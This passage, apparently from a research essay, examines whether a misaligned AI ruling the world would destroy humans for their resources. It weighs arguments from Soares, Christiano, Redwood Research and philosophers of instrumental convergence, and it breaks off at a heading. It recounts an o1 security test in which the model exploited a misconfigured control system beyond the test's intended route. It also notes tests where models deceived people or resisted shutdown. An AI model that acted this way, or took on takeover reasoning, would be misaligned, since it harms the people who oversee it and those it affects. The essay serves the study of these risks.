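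There is nothing sinister about all such changes. Hare hoped that institutions would encourage people to give up harmful pleasures, and schools try to do this every day. But Redwood Research counts it as a kind of death if an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it highly. A commenter on the same notes thought that if some goals about humans did find their way into a hostile AI, the usual result would be crude simulated people who praised it around the clock. (The commenter put this at 99% of cases, and called the number made up.)

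Obedience would not protect people from this kind of care, because the ruler would not be acting out of anger. An obedient subject with one unfulfilled wish would still be less satisfied than an altered subject with none.

One solution is for the ruler to count the wants people have before it interferes, including the wish not to be altered. But those wants may rest on mistakes. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible. If someone reaches for a glass of poison thinking it is water, a ruler that cares about them should knock it out of their hand. However, a ruler that relies on true preferences can overrule what people say they want and claim to be serving them. Metzinger's superintelligence does something very similar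 when it dismisses the wish to go on living.

### How an AI could come to have hostile aims

Someone could give an AI hostile aims on purpose. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that advanced AI could let fanatics carry out their wish to punish people forever. Hostile aims might also arise by accident, and Macé and colleagues suggest four ways this could happen in training:

- Spite could work as a commitment. If others believe that an agent will fight even at great cost to itself, they are more likely to give in to its demands, so training may favour agents that really are like that.
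- Harming others could be a direct route to reward. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, an agent can win by lowering the other scores.
- An AI could learn spite from people, for instance by imitating someone who retaliates even when it does them no good.
- An AI could learn something useful in training and then apply it too widely.

AI agents might learn to cooperate during training because each would punish any betrayal forever. Since no agent betrays another, none ever carries out the threat, and training never corrects its harshness. The agents could then finish training with a desire for endless punishment that nobody had seen them act on.

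These are hypotheses about training, and Macé and colleagues say it is very unclear how design choices would shape the goals of an AI that ended up misaligned. An AI that spends its training answering questions or fixing software would seem to gain little from spite. Macé and colleagues still propose easy precautions, such as judging agents by their own scores rather than by whether they beat other agents.

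Some evidence suggests that language models can pick up nasty traits that nobody intended. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* describes a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which found that the personas through which models talk to users can unexpectedly become "evil" or sycophantic. But a persona is a way of behaving, so a model with an evil persona does not necessarily have evil final aims.

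Redwood Research suggests that an AI might also adopt an aim about humans, such as winning their approval, because humans are so prominent in its training. People write much of the text, set the tasks and judge the answers. The AI might later pursue this aim in ways that kill people or change them beyond recognition. Redwood Research considers active motives to kill people unlikely but not negligible. Its main reason for doubt is that an AI that thought about its aims would probably endorse something less specific than a concern with the condition of the humans now alive. An AI that had learned to seek human approval, for example, might decide that it really valued success at difficult tasks, and lose interest in people.

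This may well be right about many AIs, but a less specific aim is not always kinder. An AI that started out wanting all humans to agree with it might come to want all minds to agree with it, which would not make it less hostile to people who disagree. The AI would also have to do this thinking before its values became fixed. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatics resist further reflection and try to lock in the values they already have. If an AI picked up that habit along with its hostile aims, it might never reconsider them.

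## Would an indifferent ruler destroy people for their resources?

A ruler with no hostile aims could still kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the reasoning behind that line in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares applies that reasoning only to an AI that is completely indifferent to people and all other sentient life.

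### Soares's argument

Suppose such an AI wants to make as many paperclips as it can. Animals eat plants and each other for the energy stored in them, and the AI could use that energy too. It could burn the biosphere (all the living matter on Earth) to think faster, or to launch its space probes sooner and reach more galaxies. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day, but says he has not redone the calculation for years. The figure looks roughly right for land.

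Even so, the biosphere holds very little energy compared with what the Sun gives off. Burning every living thing on Earth would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun emits in less than a thousandth of a second. An AI with a whole solar system to exploit might therefore seem to have little reason to bother with the biosphere, but Soares replies that it can harvest both. For an indifferent AI, all that would matter is whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to collect.

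Taking the Sun would kill people anyway, because the Earth would freeze. The AI might wrap the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light, or tear it apart for material. An AI that wanted a lot of matter and energy would have good reason to start with the Sun. According to *On Eating the Sun*, it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us, and the next star is about 4.25 light-years away.

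People might also get in the way. Having built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first even if people themselves were not. The AI could try to watch everyone, but Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier, because some of them would be clever and would work hard to escape its notice.

Commenters objected to this last argument. One thought that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with keeping that person fed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity with much less than a trillionth of its resources. A world-governing AI can by definition already stop rivals from emerging, so the fear of a rival is a better reason for killing people during a takeover, or just after one,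 than a century later.

But an indifferent ruler would not spare people just because guarding them took few resources. Sparing them would still mean supplying the guards and leaving people the land and sunlight they live on, and the ruler could avoid both by destroying them.

### How industrial growth would kill people

Christiano thinks a ruined climate is a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. The AI would build factories, power stations and computers as fast as it could, making the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product.

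Heat is one way this could happen. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight and keeps a steady temperature by radiating the same amount back into space. Humanity's machines and fires add only about 20 trillion watts, which is too little to matter much. But if that figure doubled every year, it would match the sunlight in about thirteen years. The planet would then have to radiate twice as much heat, which would require its average temperature to rise by roughly 50°C, even without extra greenhouse gases. Crops would fail long before that. Redwood Research includes boiling oceans among the ways an AI's industrial expansion could kill everyone.

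People might starve before the heat killed them, because the AI's mines, factories and solar panels could take up land needed for crops. If the AI put its solar collectors in space instead, their shadow could stop plants from growing across whole continents. It might also strip forests and soil for carbon and other materials, or eventually dismantle the planet.

An indifferent ruler could destroy people without ordering anyone killed. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and do not care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect". If people could no longer fight back, this would happen without a war.

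An AI could avoid most of these deaths by moving its heavy industry into space before it grew too large. But that would take time, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to wait.

### What sparing people would cost

Christiano thought that Soares should have used numbers. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He thought that keeping the Earth liveable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research similarly estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

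The AI would lose little by waiting a month. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, and an AI that left a month late would miss a few of them. But its expansion could go on for billions of years, and a month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years.

The cost also depends on what the ruler keeps. Redwood Research ranks the options, from the most expensive to the cheapest:

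- **Preserving the Earth.** The AI avoids catastrophic damage to the environment, probably for less than a billionth of its resources.
- **Keeping people in shelters.** The AI boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere, but people survive indoors.
- **Keeping people as uploads.** The AI scans people's brains and runs the copies as software, perhaps for a trillionth of its resources or less.

So a ruler that wanted only to keep people alive might still destroy everything outside the shelter. Redwood Research counts scanning people to upload them without their consent as killing them, unless they would be fine with it on reflection.

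All these figures are guesses, and they could be much too low for an AI in a hurry. It might value a paperclip today far more than a paperclip next year. Or it might be racing other AIs, in which case a few days' delay could lose it a large share of all resources, even though the AIs together would lose almost nothing. A ruler without rivals is not in such a race, so the low estimates fit it better than they fit an AI still fighting for power.

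### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence would not spare the Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources. Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, but he will not send you $77 just because he is rich. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight through to the Earth would give up the same share of the Sun's energy as $77 is of Arnault's fortune.

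The arithmetic is correct. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres, at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of that radius, so the share that hits the Earth is:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output, and the same share of $170 billion is about $77.

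Arnault is a slightly odd example, since he presumably does give money away. Yudkowsky later explained that he was not accusing Arnault of never doing good. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but he would do it because he wanted the cookie, not because he has $170 billion. Handing out money at random would not help much either, because he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

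Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did want people alive would not need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes much more, because crops waste most of the light that falls on them.

An indifferent ruler's w in the sum V + wS is zero, so people's losses, however large, don't affect its decision. It would destroy them for any gain in V, even a trillionth of its resources.

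Christiano and Redwood Research do not really dispute this. Redwood Research expects that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive. But it puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people after a takeover at only about 25%, mainly because it expects the AI to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Christiano also thinks total indifference is less likely to cause mass death than fighting between AIs, a violent takeover, or an AI with some other preference that conflicts with human survival. When he pressed Soares on whether an AI might care a tiny bit about people, Soares answered that his post was about an AI that does not.

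### Goals that can be satisfied

An indifferent ruler would not always gain from using up the Earth. That would depend partly on whether its goal was insatiable, meaning that more resources would always serve it better. Making as many paperclips as possible and calculating as many digits of pi as possible are both insatiable goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow describes an AI with a goal that can be satisfied. It wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or taking you apart would be irrational for this AI, because it would only delay the delivery.

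*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about survival. An AI sent to fetch coffee has a reason to survive, since it can't fetch coffee if it is dead, but that reason lasts only until the coffee arrives. Goals that cover more of the world and more of the future give an AI reason to seek survival and resources on a much larger scale.

Some goals that look modest can use unlimited resources. Suppose a ruler wants one particular statue to stand forever. Keeping it upright this year takes very little, but the ruler can always make it a bit safer with thicker walls, more guards, or a defence against asteroids, and each improvement takes more material. Such a ruler would leave people alone only if it were content with a statue that was safe enough.

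A ruler might also not want to expand. Redwood Research mentions an AI that does not care about industrial growth, or that dislikes change in itself. If such an AI shared power with others, any of them that wanted to grow could do so unless the rest stopped it. A sole ruler would have no such rivals, though people might still die as a side effect of its other actions.

A ruler indifferent to people is a less comforting case, because it would be safe to live near only if the things it needed were elsewhere. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because groups with conflicting goals have often found ways to live without catastrophe. But most of those groups could not have taken everything while losing almost nothing. Even an AI that wanted to build something in another galaxy might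 start by using the Sun to fuel the trip.

People's weakness would give an AI less reason to harm them out of fear or need, but the AI could still destroy them to take their resources, much as a developer drains a marsh without fearing the frogs. An AI that can do everything without people has no need to enslave them and little to fear from them. It could get extremely rich by lawful means and leave people far behind, without the extra effort of getting rid of them. This is a sensible reason to expect less violence from an AI that operates among other powerful AIs and under enforced laws.

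Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at an easygoing superintelligence. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training them to do so teaches them to persist. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a program during a security test and retrieve a hidden text, but the program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

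This is good evidence that the model was persistent, but not that its goal was insatiable, since printing the text completed its task. Yudkowsky's other arguments are more relevant to whether an AI's goals would be insatiable. A lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, because that would take the least effort. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different aims, probably at least one of them can always be served a little better with a little more energy. That aim alone would give the AI a reason to take all of the Sun's energy, even if the other ninety-nine were easy to satisfy.

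An AI that is easy to satisfy has little reason to take over the world, so an AI that has taken it over probably wanted a great deal. This reasoning does not apply if people put the AI in charge on purpose, or if it seized power only to stop anyone from interfering with some small project.

### Do most goals lead to a search for power?

Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence suggests that an AI with almost any final goal would want resources. Several philosophers have disputed this since 2024, but they attack different steps of the argument.

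Gallow argues that an AI will not necessarily pursue resources just because they would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. He thinks the same could be true of a superintelligence, even if it seems able to get rich with no real downside. A downside is just something you do not want, he argues, so nobody can know what the downsides are for an AI without knowing what it wants. An AI that loved calculating pi might not want to stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms.

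To test the thesis, Gallow imagines an AI with desires picked at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings more resources. But he does find weaker biases towards options that leave less to chance, keep the AI's desires as they are, or give it more choices later. For example, if the AI can take one of ten prizes offered on successive days, the first has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so the AI will probably wait.

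But having more choices does not always make an AI safer or more powerful. Gallow describes a game in which the AI can either stay alive for certain, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. A bias towards further choices can lead it to play Russian roulette.

These results depend on how Gallow picks the desires. In his model, you can't infer how much the AI likes one possible world from how much it likes another. But if an AI that wants paperclips likes a world with a million of them, it will like a world with two million even more. Soares's argument is about goals of this kind. Gallow has shown that randomness alone would not produce a desire for resources, but an AI that had this desire for some other reason would be no less dangerous. He recommends empirical work on what future AIs are likely to want.

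In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles between outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option widens that range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. But most real options widen the range in some directions and narrow it in others, so it can be impossible to say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants.

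Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to a quarter, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in twelve. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should rule it out, while an agent that likes only one should raise its chance, since a quarter is better than a ninth.

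Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is attractive to almost any agent. This is a reason to worry about AIs that could rule the world. He leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would accept any toppings anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. People who want to keep the Sun and an AI that wants to enclose it could not both get what they want so easily.

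In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions the step from wanting some power to wanting so much that humanity loses everything. He would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without wiping out its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least a little weight to the welfare of people abroad.

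Both examples describe agents that care about something besides their own success. A man with no interest in fairness, the law or other people might well rob the bank. The examples therefore give us reason to doubt that an AI would be indifferent, but little reason to think that an indifferent AI would spare people.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. They shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and show that at least as many shuffles favour keeping more states within reach as favour giving them up. An agent that is switched off can't reach any other state, so most shuffles favour avoiding being switched off.

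Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. Either this is an easy way to make AIs safe, or a clever agent would notice that the dreams are all much the same, in which case counting states does not predict much about what it will do.

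Thorstad's last objection is that training does not shuffle an AI's values at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling those preferences would make him a criminal, but this does not mean he came close to becoming one, because his upbringing did not shape his values at random. He thinks an AI trained on vast amounts of human writing would be unlikely to misunderstand its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise what people would object to, but not that it cared.

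Other papers raise narrower doubts:

- Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), questions the idea that resources "promote" most goals. He argues that the thesis needs an account of what promoting a goal is, and that the existing accounts do not support its frightening versions.
- Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. If an agent drops a goal, it is not then failing to pursue a goal that it has. This matters for whether a ruler's values would stay fixed, but not for what it would do with the Sun if they did.
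- *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that survival may be useful for many goals, but argues that it takes strong extra premises to conclude that people would find it catastrophically hard to shut an AI down. After an AI has won, nobody can shut it down anyway.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea of an AI with one overriding goal. AIs learn from texts that express many different human values, and the paper argues that having many values helps an intelligent system adapt to an unpredictable world. An AI with many aims is more likely to have one that gives some weight to what people want, as Christiano hopes, but it is also more likely to have one that no amount of energy can satisfy. An AI with both would not be indifferent to people, and their fate would depend on the relative strength of the two aims.

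## How much care for people would be enough to protect them, and would an AI have it?

An indifferent ruler would destroy people for any gain. But the gain would probably be tiny, so a ruler that cared about people even slightly might leave them alone. How much it would need to care depends on how much it would give up by sparing them, and on exactly what it cares about.

### The threshold

Suppose a ruler wants to make paperclips. Using every resource within reach for this is worth 1 to it, using half of them is worth half as much, and so on. The ruler also gives a weight of w to sparing people, which takes up a share c of its resources. In the sum V + wS, V is the share of resources that goes into paperclips, and S is 1 if the ruler spares people and 0 if it does not.

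The ruler gets a total of 1 if it destroys people and (1 − *c*) + *w* if it spares them, so it spares them whenever *w* is greater than *c*.

Suppose *w* is one in a million, so the ruler would give up at most a millionth of everything for people's sake. If *c* is one in a billion, in line with the low estimates, the ruler spares people, and would still do so if *c* were almost a thousand times larger. If *c* is one in a hundred, the ruler destroys them, and would still do so if it cared five thousand times as much.

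A ruler could face the higher figure just by being impatient. If it considers a paperclip next month worth 1% less than a paperclip today, delaying its whole project by a month lowers the project's value by 1%. That is a discount of about 11% a year, which is steep for a human investor but not bizarre. People's lives could therefore depend on how patient the ruler is, which has nothing to do with how it feels about them.

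Redwood Research points out that an impatient AI is less likely to take over the world, because much of what it would gain may have lost its appeal by the time the takeover is finished. Such an AI would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans. This is less reassuring if the takeover is quick, or if people put the AI in charge themselves.

### A small share or a small amount?

Redwood Research uses "slight" care to mean that an AI would give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of its resources. A commenter on its notes called this a fallacy, because caring slightly about something doesn't necessarily mean spending a small share of your resources on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you don't spend 1% of your fruit budget on apples. You buy only peaches, unless you also want variety. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer that the Earth survive and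 still rather have an extra galaxy. That galaxy may be only a billionth of those within reach, but our own contains a hundred billion stars.

If a ruler would give up one star for people's sake, but not two, then the more stars it can reach, the smaller the share it will give up. If it can reach a million stars and sparing people takes a billionth of what it can reach, it loses a thousandth of a star and spares them. If it can reach a hundred billion stars, sparing people would take a hundred stars, so it destroys them.

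Redwood Research replied that both kinds of preference are possible, and that it was predicting the kind that scales with wealth. It thought that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter found it "absolutely bonkers" to expect such restraint from a superintelligence, since it looks like the human habit of ignoring the size of numbers.

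A ruler need not be bad with numbers to behave this way, however. It could instead get less and less out of each extra star. Suppose its project is worth *a* × ln *R* when it has resources *R*, so that every doubling is worth the same. Giving up a share *c* then costs it

*a* ln *R* − *a* ln((1 − *c*)*R*) = −*a* ln(1 − *c*) ≈ *ac*

The loss no longer depends on *R*, so the ruler loses the same amount whether it owns one galaxy or a billion. A little care would protect people much more reliably under this kind of ruler than under one that wanted its billionth galaxy as much as its first.

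Another commenter estimated that, at the limits of technology, the matter needed to keep one person minimally comfortable for one second could instead do as much computing as all of today's computers would do in three billion years. At the commenter's figure of eight tonnes of matter per person, eight billion people would still need only about three parts in 10¹⁷ of the solar system's mass. Whether that is a lot depends on the kind of ruler.

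### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

Christiano made the case for slight care in an exchange with Soares on LessWrong. He used "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of existing weak agents. He considered only tiny amounts of it, enough for an AI to go to trivial trouble for a weak species but not to make big sacrifices.

Christiano argued that humans care at least this much about weaker agents. People care a little about actual cows getting what cows want. If they only liked the look of cows, they could satisfy that taste better by designing nicer cow-shaped objects. Humans kill cows for something they value, not for an arbitrarily small gain. Christiano thought humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist.

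Hardly anyone would kill a cow for a billionth of their income. That is the relevant test, though cows may seem a poor example because people eat so many of them.

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and Christiano found it strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans. Slight kindness takes so few resources that selection would barely act against it. If an AI ends up with a messy collection of preferences, as humans have, each one is another chance that it will be somewhat kind.

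He answered several objections in advance:

- **We are asking about kindness only because humans have it.** Someone who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole has not shown any skill. This would be a fair complaint if Christiano had predicted that AIs would love art because humans do. But any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind, so humans did not pick the question to suit themselves.
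- **Human kindness is a side effect of attachment to babies and relatives.** AI training could have side effects too, since it favours AIs that do what people like or at least appear kind.
- **Human kindness depended on many accidents.** Yudkowsky had listed about ten, including people's need to trade favours and their use of empathy to understand one another. Christiano replied that if so many separate things encourage kindness, other minds will probably have some of their own.
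- **Nobody knows how to align an AI.** Evolution was not trying to make humans kind either.

Christiano found one argument against his view impressive. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly stupid, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness is a serious handicap in training, enough training will remove it. Christiano doubted that kindness would be a handicap in most of the tasks AIs are trained on.

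Soares accepted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences "in precisely the right way". He doubted that an AI would do it that way, and called what Christiano was describing "pseudokindness". An AI might spend its trillionth on granting wishes, for example, and only the most careful people would survive getting what they wished for. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. It would also have to choose between what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, and what they would want after much thought.

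He also denied that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. Soares might spend $5 to give all the world's fish whatever they wanted, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into beings that understood friendship. He guessed that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it about friendship too, instead of simply fulfilling its desires. Humans who care about the weak also have opinions about what the weak should become, and an AI would have different opinions.

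Christiano thought this misdescribed how most people help others. If the creatures you are helping hate what you are doing, you try something else. Some utilitarians might "help" a species in a way that it considered as bad as murder, but most people would ask the creatures, learn that they did not want this, and not do it. They would not need a theory of what the creatures would want if they were wiser.

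Soares worried more about help that people would accept than about help they would refuse. They might agree to every step and still end up in a situation they would have rejected at the start. He pointed out that plenty of teenagers have silly philosophies, and that some might commit to them permanently if they had the power to.

After the exchange, Soares found it a little more plausible that an AI with more or less random aims would keep people alive but warp them in some direction it preferred. He estimated at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that such aims would include a preference about existing agents. The participants still disagreed about whether ordinary consideration for others is a simple idea that many kinds of mind would arrive at, or one narrow form of consideration among a great many.

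Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about whether people would survive. Most people show by what they say and do that they want to stay alive, and most would still want to after thinking it over. An AI that killed them would therefore frustrate their preferences under almost any of Soares's interpretations of that word. Soares's examples give more reason to worry about what kind of lives people would have.

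Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different concern, that a superintelligence might come to think "the preferences of existing weak agents" does not refer to anything real. He compared this to how a person from a premodern society might be shocked that future humans would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people ignore the gods because they no longer believe in them, not out of cruelty. Fixed values would not prevent a similar change in an AI, because its understanding of the world could change while its final aims stayed the same.

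Christiano took this to mean that humans, too, would lose nearly all their kindness if they thought for long enough, and he did not believe it. Also, humans stopped making sacrifices to the gods because they concluded that the gods did not exist, and a superintelligence is unlikely to conclude that about humans.

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggested starting with strict non-intervention, in which the AI leaves people and their surroundings undisturbed, and then working out which outside influences are acceptable. He thought preferences were the wrong place to start. Non-intervention is close to the rule against entering other people's homes or taking their property, which a ruler could follow even if w were zero.

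### Beings that are easier to please

The threshold assumes the ruler cares about the people who already exist. If it cares about satisfying wants in general, it can spend the same resources on somebody else.

Suppose the ruling AI sets aside enough energy to keep every human alive, at roughly 100 watts per person. If it can build a contented digital mind that runs on one watt, the same energy will support a hundred of them for every human. The AI could then set aside far more energy than people need, and people would still die because it used the energy for digital minds instead. Soares made a similar point to Christiano, that an AI may not spend even a millionth of its resources on something it likes if something slightly different is a better use of them.

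Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to other motives in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their book's website. Even if an AI valued fascinating minds and found humans fascinating, it could probably build minds that fascinated it more. If it valued humans as relics of its own history, it could keep a digital record of where their atoms had been instead of keeping them alive.

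The replacements might even have a good moral case. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers digital minds that have unusually great needs or can live extraordinarily good lives. Such minds could have stronger claims to scarce resources than humans do, so humans could defensibly keep less even if nobody violated anyone's rights. A ruler that cared about everyone impartially might feel obliged to give these minds most of what people live on.

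Care for particular individuals avoids this problem. The father who bought his daughter a drum kit would not exchange her for a girl who was happy with a colouring book. Christiano built this kind of care into his definition by asking about agents who happen to exist. Habryka suspected that, after enough thought, he himself would stop giving beings special consideration just because they were already alive. Such a change of mind seems to be the more serious danger, because a ruler could undergo it and still think of itself as kind.

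### Races and forgotten priorities

Even a patient AI can lose a lot of power by sparing people if it has competitors. Suppose two AIs are equally powerful and each doubles its industry every month. If one of them pauses for a month to protect people, its share of the total falls from half to a third. But if both paused, neither would fall behind. Redwood Research counts a race in which AIs cannot coordinate as one of the cases in which caring slightly about people would not be enough to protect them.

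A race might also change which AIs exist by the end of it. One LessWrong commenter argued that AIs will build new AIs, that those best at seizing resources will spread, and that tiny amounts of care will wear away over the generations. Another replied that an AI that cares a little about people and a lot about long-run power can do whatever the competition requires and be kind once it is safe. On this view, slight care could survive the race, but people might die before the AI is safe enough to act on it. A ruler that no longer has rivals may still have come to power through such a race.

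Care may also fail to protect people because the AI never gets round to acting on it. Redwood Research notes that people and organisations hardly ever attend to very small priorities that are unrelated to what they are already doing, even when these would take little effort. For example, most people would prefer that a worm on the pavement did not dry out, but they walk past it even though moving it would take only a few seconds. Redwood Research thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would neglect people in this way.

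The commenter with the peaches thought neglect more likely when a task takes many steps, because an AI that only slightly prefers the task has many chances to do something else. If it has a 90% chance of carrying on at each of a hundred steps, it will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. But an AI that planned consistently, rather than wavering at each step, could decide once to protect people and hand the job to a machine that did nothing else.

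Humans' treatment of chimpanzees shows how other wants can outweigh care. Many humans love chimpanzees and try to protect them, and hardly anyone wants to exterminate them, but they are still endangered because humans also want land and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, and add that humans never had to choose between keeping their own territory and taking the chimpanzees', because they could have both.

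The comparison with chimpanzees is less bleak than it looks, at least for a single ruler. The people who love chimpanzees mostly don't control the people who cut down the forests. If a person who loved chimpanzees ruled the world, chimpanzees would probably be doing much better. A world-governing AI with even a modest concern for people would likewise control those whose work could harm them.

### Would an AI care in the right way?

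Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI would not care enough about people to protect them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that being partly aligned is different from giving a small weight to the right thing. If developers somehow gave a superintelligence every human value except a liking for novelty, it might fill the future with endless repeats of the same best day. They add that an AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice, because it could behave that way for all sorts of reasons.

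Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AIs will pick up preferences simply by reading about them. Humans do take on odd concerns from their surroundings, but they suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and life in tribes. If an AI did pick up a small wish for "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would distort that wish. Even humans who love nature might remove malaria mosquitoes and agonising parasites if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things about it.

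Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of slight care gone wrong include an AI that:

- grants every wish, until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed;
- enforces the morals of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years;
- counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous ones;
- puts everybody's minds into a simulation and leaves them alone, so that whoever masters it first becomes dictator for ever.

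They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, and they do not expect an AI to care even this much.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about AI motives, mainly because of how developers train AIs. A modern language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn early what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harm. By contrast, evolution could not make humans want to spread their genes as such, because humans had no concept of a gene until recently. He thinks training can more easily build a motive out of a concept the model already has, though he concedes that an AI can know what kindness is without being kind.

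He also thinks worried observers learn selectively from events. Many of them were alarmed in 2023 when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Anyone who took Sydney as evidence that alignment is hard should also take the scarcity of similar cases since then as evidence that it is easier than they feared. When models have deceived people or resisted being shut down in tests, it has mostly been for reasons humans can recognise, such as finishing a task. Carlsmith had yet to see a really worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of something alien to humans.

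In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier ...*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human writing makes human concepts more likely to shape an AI's motives, but they think the chance is still too low. They compare this to monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than Shakespeare's complete works, especially if someone corrects their typos, but will still never produce that act. Human words may get mixed up with an AI's drives without the AI pursuing what people mean by them.

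The monkey analogy assumes much of what it is supposed to show. Monkeys hit keys without regard to the result, while developers repeatedly test a model's behaviour and retrain it. But developers can only correct behaviour they see, and Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about what an AI would do with options it has never had.

Carlsmith agrees with them about more than one might expect, in an essay he wrote shortly before he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He thinks it quite plausible that AIs' motives are strange underneath, and the records of one model's reasoning during a test gave him a creepy sense of an alien mind. He also accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that if an AI optimises the long-term future extremely hard for slightly wrong values, the result will be roughly worthless to humans. He makes an exception for values that give real weight to something exactly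 right.

His optimism depends on not building such an AI. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can have rather odd motives and still be safe, just as an image classifier can be useful even if it misreads certain doctored pictures that would never fool a person. This is a sensible goal for developers, but it gives little reason to think that an AI already governing the world would be safe. For that case, he has only his argument that human writing gives an AI a head start on human concepts, and his hope that AIs will reject some actions outright instead of weighing their results. An AI with a firm enough rule of that kind might refuse to destroy people no matter how small w was.

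Redwood Research is between the two sides. It has estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough about people to protect them. It thinks outsiders could also give an AI a reason to keep people alive by offering it something in return.

### What current models say they prefer

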